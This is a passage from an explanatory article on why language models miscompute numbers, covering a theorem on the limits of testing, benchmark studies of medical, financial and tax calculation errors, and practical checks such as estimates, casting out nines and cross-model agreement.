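In a chain of thought, each step can read all the earlier ones. Because the text keeps growing, the number of possible inputs has no limit. By the second theorem, no finite set of tests can then guarantee that a model is correct, no matter how long the tests are.

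The proof constructs a model that passes any given set of tests and fails later. Its task is trivial. It starts in a state u and has to write u again after every step. One part of the network looks up the right answer and gives it a lead of R over the wrong state, v. An attention head meanwhile averages over all the text so far and adds a small amount to the logit of v. At step i, that amount is

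push = 4R(i + 2) / (K + 2i + 6)

The constant K sets how much attention the head gives to the very first token, where it finds nothing to add. As the text grows, the first token's share of the attention shrinks and the push rises toward 2R. The model makes its first error when the push exceeds R. With K = 203, for example:

| Step | Push toward the wrong state | Model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 R | u |
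| 50 | 0.67 R | u |
| 100 | 0.998 R | u |
| 101 | 1.002 R | v |

Testing this model on every length up to 100 would reveal no errors. Testing up to 1,000 would also reveal none in a model with a larger K that first fails at step 1,001. If these models could read only the current state and the current step, as in Sketchpad, they would be correct at every length.

The theorem doesn't predict that real models fail this way, though the mechanism resembles the one that Raju and Netrapalli propose for long calculations. It also doesn't rule out guarantees based on something other than tests. If someone could prove that the earlier text never shifts any logit by as much as half the smallest margin, a model that reads its own working would be exact too. Nobody has such a proof for GPT-6.1 Sol and similar models, so their accuracy on long sums remains an estimate.

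### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the model's steps but not the program around them. The runtime arranges the digits, chooses which cells to show and controls the order of the steps in division. If it misaligned the columns, the model would add the wrong digits, even if it did each addition correctly. Mohsenvand didn't prove in Lean that the runtime presents only the 2,446 views or that its procedures compute the right functions. Instead, the runtime checks each view as it runs, and no view outside this set appeared in any experiment.

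Sketchpad therefore resembles a calculator, which also relies on a conventional program, but it is far slower, taking about a tenth of a second per step on a laptop. It also shows that a trained network can produce every digit of a result with a guarantee at all lengths.

Mohsenvand trained a second version of the model for conversation, teaching it to use the grid when needed and to write the calculation itself. This version used the grid in 98.9% of the cases that called for it, compared with 80.9% for the original model with four examples in its prompt. But it wrote the wrong calculation for about 7% of the word problems in a test with new phrasings.

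The extra training also made the model less accurate on 1,069 school mathematics problems that Mohsenvand had not used before. The retrained model got 49.1% right, compared with 54.9% for the original. It did worse both when it used the grid and when it answered directly, so Mohsenvand attributes the loss to weaker multi-step reasoning.

An exact procedure can't correct mistakes in the numbers it is given. In the problem about the baker's flour, if the model left out the last amount, 758 pounds, the grid would add the remaining amounts correctly and return 1887, which is not the total the problem asks for.

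## How to judge and check a number a model gives

A model's figure can be wrong even if every sum behind it is right. Hiray, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences*, quote a card agreement that sets the minimum payment at 2% of the balance or $15, whichever is greater, plus any amount past due or over the credit limit. Suppose a customer who is within the limit has a balance of $1,480 and $25 past due. The payment is $29.60 + $25 = $54.60, and a model can miss it in four ways:

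| Source of error | What the model does | Payment it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input figure | Uses last month's balance, $1,840 | $61.80 |
| Wrong formula | Leaves out the amount past due | $29.60 |
| Wrong calculation | Drops a carry when adding $29.60 and $25 | $44.60 |
| Wrong transcription | Gets $54.60 but writes it with two digits swapped | $45.60 |

A calculator prevents only arithmetic errors. If the model chooses the wrong balance, the calculator will return exactly 2% of that wrong balance. The model can also miscopy figures when it enters them or when it copies the result into its answer. Wu and colleagues found that some models use a calculator badly when they have one.

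### What remains after the arithmetic is right

Medical calculations show this division clearly, because the model has to choose a formula, find the patient's values in a doctor's notes and then calculate. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, tested models on 940 such problems and used another language model to label the errors. For Llama 3.1 8B they compared ordinary written working with two aids, running the calculation as code and looking up the formula in a library:

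| Type of error | Written working | Code only | Formula lookup only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 757 | 776 | 211 | 170 |
| Wrong value taken from the notes | 301 | 416 | 213 | 237 |
| Missing value | 308 | 430 | 142 | 131 |
| Wrong unit conversion | 204 | 181 | 107 | 83 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 91 | 318 | 74 |

Using code eliminated almost four fifths of the arithmetic errors but did not reduce the number of wrong formulas. One answer can contain several errors, and the automatic labels matched experts' labels only about three quarters of the time, so small differences in the table mean little.

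A model can reach a good final answer despite a bad step. The usual scoring for these problems accepts any result within 5% of the reference. When Wang and colleagues also required the right formula, the right values and precise arithmetic, GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) found the same order of importance with newer models. Adding the formula to the prompt raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, which could already run code, from 51.9% to 81.5%. Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that recalling the formula accounts for about 30 percentage points of the difficulty, arithmetic for 5 to 13, and finding the right values for 3 to 5. GPT-5.2-Thinking, with search and tools on, solved 140 of the 198 problems that GLM-4.6V still got wrong.

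Of the 58 that remained, 19 came from mistakes in the reference answers or the scoring. The benchmark's calculators contained more than 20 errors. In one, a misspelled variable name removed the points for liver disease from every patient who had it. A program with an error like that gives the same wrong score every time, so exact execution doesn't justify trusting an unchecked formula.

Financial questions follow the same pattern. Hiray and colleagues wrote 1,800 questions about 27 credit card agreements and gave them to eleven models, with and without code. Counting answers within 5% as correct, code raised GPT-5 from 76.7% to 79.0% and Gemini 3.0 Pro from 77.6% to 79.1%. Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker model, gained more, from 69.6% to 75.8%. The researchers also read 50 wrong answers from GPT-OSS-120B. In 35 the model had applied a wrong formula, in 27 it had overlooked a condition, and in only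 7 had it miscalculated. (Some answers had more than one error.)

With a tolerance of only 0.2%, GPT-5 with code was right 72.4% of the time. On another 6.6% of the questions, its answer was close but wrong. Arithmetic slips are unlikely to be the cause, since a program did the arithmetic, but a slightly wrong rule can produce such errors. For example, simple interest on $2,000 at 24% a year comes to $39.45 for 30 days, while interest compounded daily comes to $39.83, about 1% more.

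Models are also weak at finding the right figure in a long document. *FinMMDocR* (2025), a test built on financial documents with text, tables and charts, classes only 5 of 100 examined errors as faulty computation. Misread documents were the most common cause. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026) compares a basic system with one that searches documents better and runs code. With the second system, arithmetic errors fell from 208 to 25, but errors on questions that needed several tables went from 76 to 77.

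### Taxes and doses

A tax return combines long rules with simple sums. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models without tools on 51 fairly simple US returns, giving them all the information needed. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32% of the returns completely right, and 52% if each line could be off by up to $5.

A calculator wouldn't have prevented one of the near misses, because Claude Opus 4 did the arithmetic correctly but used the wrong method. To find the tax on a taxable income of $26,000, it applied the published rates, 10% of the first $16,550 and 12% of the other $9,450, and got $2,789. But for incomes below $100,000, the tax authority requires people to use a printed table, which gives $2,792 for incomes from $26,000 up to $26,050. These models date from 2025, and later ones may do better, but the tax software that supplied the reference answers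 follows the rules the same way every time.

Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026), in *User Beware*, asked six chatbots for antibiotic doses for three invented patients with failing kidneys. They ran the test from July to September 2025, mostly on free versions, and didn't control whether a chatbot ran code. Agreement with doses from the medical literature ranged from 28% for Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a system made for clinicians. When one person asked the same chatbot the same question three times, the highest daily dose was sometimes eleven times the lowest.

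In one answer, Claude recommended 320 to 400 mg a day for a child weighing 10 kg and stated that this was 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour, when it is 1.3 to 1.7. Redoing the conversion would reveal the tenfold error, but not that the daily dose was less than half of what the literature recommends. The equations in the answer made both figures look well founded.

A model can also give a dangerous number by leaving out a rule. In *Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models*, Suppan, Fubini and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT in June 2024 and found that it gave unsafe doses of local anesthetic in 9 of 10 cases. The models tested have long since been replaced. Under a simpler rule that uses only the patient's actual weight, 4 of the 10 doses were too high, so many of the unsafe doses came from ignoring adjustments for things like age, pregnancy and kidney disease.

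### Lists to be totaled

When a model adds a plain list of numbers, there is hardly any formula to get wrong, so the main risk is again a calculation error. In December 2025 Wes McKinney, the engineer behind the data-analysis library pandas, published the post *Can LLMs give us AGI if they are bad at arithmetic?* Goldsmith (2026), in *Let's Call It ~0-SUM Engineering*, reports its main result, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 both began to fail at about 20 to 25 numbers when McKinney had them add lists of single-digit numbers.

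Goldsmith then gave a newer model an invoice with 25 lines. The model returned a total of $9,094.31 instead of the correct $9,194.33. In this single trial, the error was small enough that a reader would probably accept either figure.

How far to trust a number depends on the model and its settings. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, had models multiply seven pairs of numbers five times each, up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 right, while Amazon Nova 2 Lite got 10. In 2026, the programmer Simon Willison reported that a compressed version of Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning turned off got 1,195 of 5,070 additions written in words right, or 24%.

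Having the model write a program to add the list removes the calculation errors, but the model may still copy the list wrongly into the program. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, tested this copying with eleven open-weight models and decimal numbers of about 28 digits. With 100 numbers, 41% of the programs contained every number exactly. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of 4,400 programs did. Even gpt-oss-120b, which copied every list of 100 numbers correctly, copied on average only 74% of the numbers in lists of 300.

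A limit on output length may have cut off some of the programs, and shorter numbers would be easier to copy. A program with missing numbers is dangerous because it still runs and prints an exact total of the numbers it contains. For a long list, the program should read the original file so that the model doesn't have to retype the numbers.

Comparing the number of items also helps, as long as a program does the counting. In tests by Dai and Fan, the typical model could reliably count identical items only up to about 50, and the best up to 627.

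### What repeated answers can show

Asking again at temperature zero tests only whether the answer is reproducible. Sampling several answers at a higher temperature is more informative because it reveals when the leading digit is only narrowly ahead. In the invented example from the beginning, where the wrong 9 had a probability of 60%, fifteen samples of that digit would all match only about once in 2,000 tries. If the 9 led by 5 logits instead of 0.4, they would all match about 90% of the time.

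In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether disagreement among samples reveals errors, using factual questions rather than arithmetic. They drew fifteen samples at temperature 0.5 and separated the errors that varied from those that appeared in every sample. Disagreement detected the varying errors well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUROC for the constant errors was 0.36 to 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many constant ones, so their greater accuracy doesn't make agreement among their samples correspondingly more reliable.

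*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) works out how much agreement would be enough. Let P be the share of samples that give the right answer, and suppose that no single wrong answer gets more than 1/L of the rest:

largest wrong share ≤ (1 − P) / L

A wrong answer can then have at most 1/L of all the samples, so an answer with a larger share must be right. If L is 2, any answer with more than half of the samples is right. If L is 1, all the wrong samples may give the same answer, so even full agreement doesn't show that the answer is right.

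On problems where the most common answer was wrong, the median value of L was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model. This corresponds to an agreement threshold of 67% to 75%, but half of those problems had a lower L and needed more agreement. L is unknown for a new question, so 80% agreement is evidence that the answer is correct but doesn't guarantee it.

A different model is a better second opinion than another sample from the same one. Tan and colleagues looked at the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) goes further and uses four models from different families. They were unanimous but wrong on 6 of 198 hard science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. (Zero in 530 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.)

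Only four of the six cases were genuine shared errors, and they came from shared conventions. In one, all four models gave an energy as 1,900 kJ per mole, the usual unit in chemistry, but the reference answer was 11.44 kJ per gram. A person who checked the units would have corrected this, but adding more models that follow the same convention would not have.

Asking a model to review a finished document is an even weaker check. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tests how well models find errors in financial documents, using the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. The score fell from 40% for documents of about 2,500 words to 17% for documents of about 50,000. A model's account of its method and its stated confidence cannot replace a check either, since both can be wrong along with the answer.

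### Checking with a pencil

A rough estimate can catch an error in the size of a number if the estimate itself is off by less than that error. If someone rounds each of the 25 invoice lines to the nearest $10, the rounding errors partly cancel and the estimated total is typically off by about $15, which is close enough to expose a $100 error in the model's total. Rounding to the nearest $100 would hide that error, because the estimate would typically be off by about $145.

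Qwen3-4B's error in the opening sum is less than one part in ten million, too small for any practical estimate to expose. A check called casting out nines finds it in a minute by comparing remainders after division by 9. These are easy to get because every power of ten leaves a remainder of 1, so a number has the same remainder as the sum of its digits.

| Number | Sum of digits | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
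| 651507672825 | 54 | 0 |
| 369229089834 | 63 | 0 |
| 294552136401 | 42 | 6 |
| Expected for the total | | 0 + 0 + 6 = 6 |
| 1315289000060 (the model's answer) | 35 | 8 |
| 1315288899060 (the correct answer) | 60 | 6 |

The model's answer leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 9, but the correct answer must leave 6, so the model's answer is wrong. It is too large by 101,000, which is 100,000 + 1,000, and each of those parts adds 1 to the remainder.

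Comparing remainders after division by 9 always catches a single wrong carry, because the error changes the result by exactly one power of ten and the remainder by 1. In the flour problem, 771 + 611 + 505 should have remainder 6, but Gemma's answer, 1987, has remainder 7. The check also works for products if you multiply the remainders. It catches any single wrong digit except a 0 in place of a 9 or the reverse.

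The remainder check fails when an error is a multiple of 9. Swapping two digits causes such an error, so $45.60 passes in place of $54.60. Misaligning a number by one place before adding it does too, since the shift multiplies the number by 10 and leaves its remainder unchanged. In the earlier example, 555555 + 123456, the correct 679011 and the misaligned 5679006 both have remainder 6. The estimate catches this error, because 560,000 + 120,000 is nowhere near 5.7 million. The two checks together are much stronger than either alone, though a wrong answer of about the right size still passes the remainder check roughly one time in nine if its error is random.

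### Why a plausible answer proves little

People often check only that a total is about the right size and perhaps that its last digit is right. Language models tend to get both right, since they compute the two partly by separate means. *Characterizing arithmetic length generalization performance in large language models* reports that the first digit and the last few are more often correct than the middle ones. When Gemini 3.7 Flash miscounted in Dai and Fan's test, it was exactly 100 short in 32 of 47 errors, which left the last digit right.

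A test is of little use if most wrong answers pass it. Suppose a model gets 90% of some kind of sum right, and 80% of its wrong answers still have the correct last digit. Seeing that an answer's last digit is correct then raises the chance that the whole answer is right only from 90% to 92%. If the last digits of the wrong answers were random, the chance would rise to 99%.

### Choosing a check

When a number has real consequences, the calculation should run as code or in a spreadsheet. A person should compare the input figures and their units with the source, read the rule and its conditions in the original document, and test the formula on a case with a known answer. The final figure should come directly from the program's output.

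| Kind of question | Example | Sufficient check |
|---|---|---|
| Rough figure, little at stake | Paint for a room | A rough estimate |
| Short sum that must be exact | Splitting a bill | A calculator, or an estimate and the remainder check |
| List to be totaled | Expense claim | A spreadsheet that reads the original list, with the number of items compared |
| Amount set by a rule | Card fee or interest | The rule read in the original, then a calculator |
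| Figure that others will rely on | Accounts or a tax return | Executed code or dedicated software, with inputs, formula and output inspected |
| Figure that could injure someone | Dose of a drug | A validated calculator or executed code, with every input, unit and rule inspected by a qualified person |
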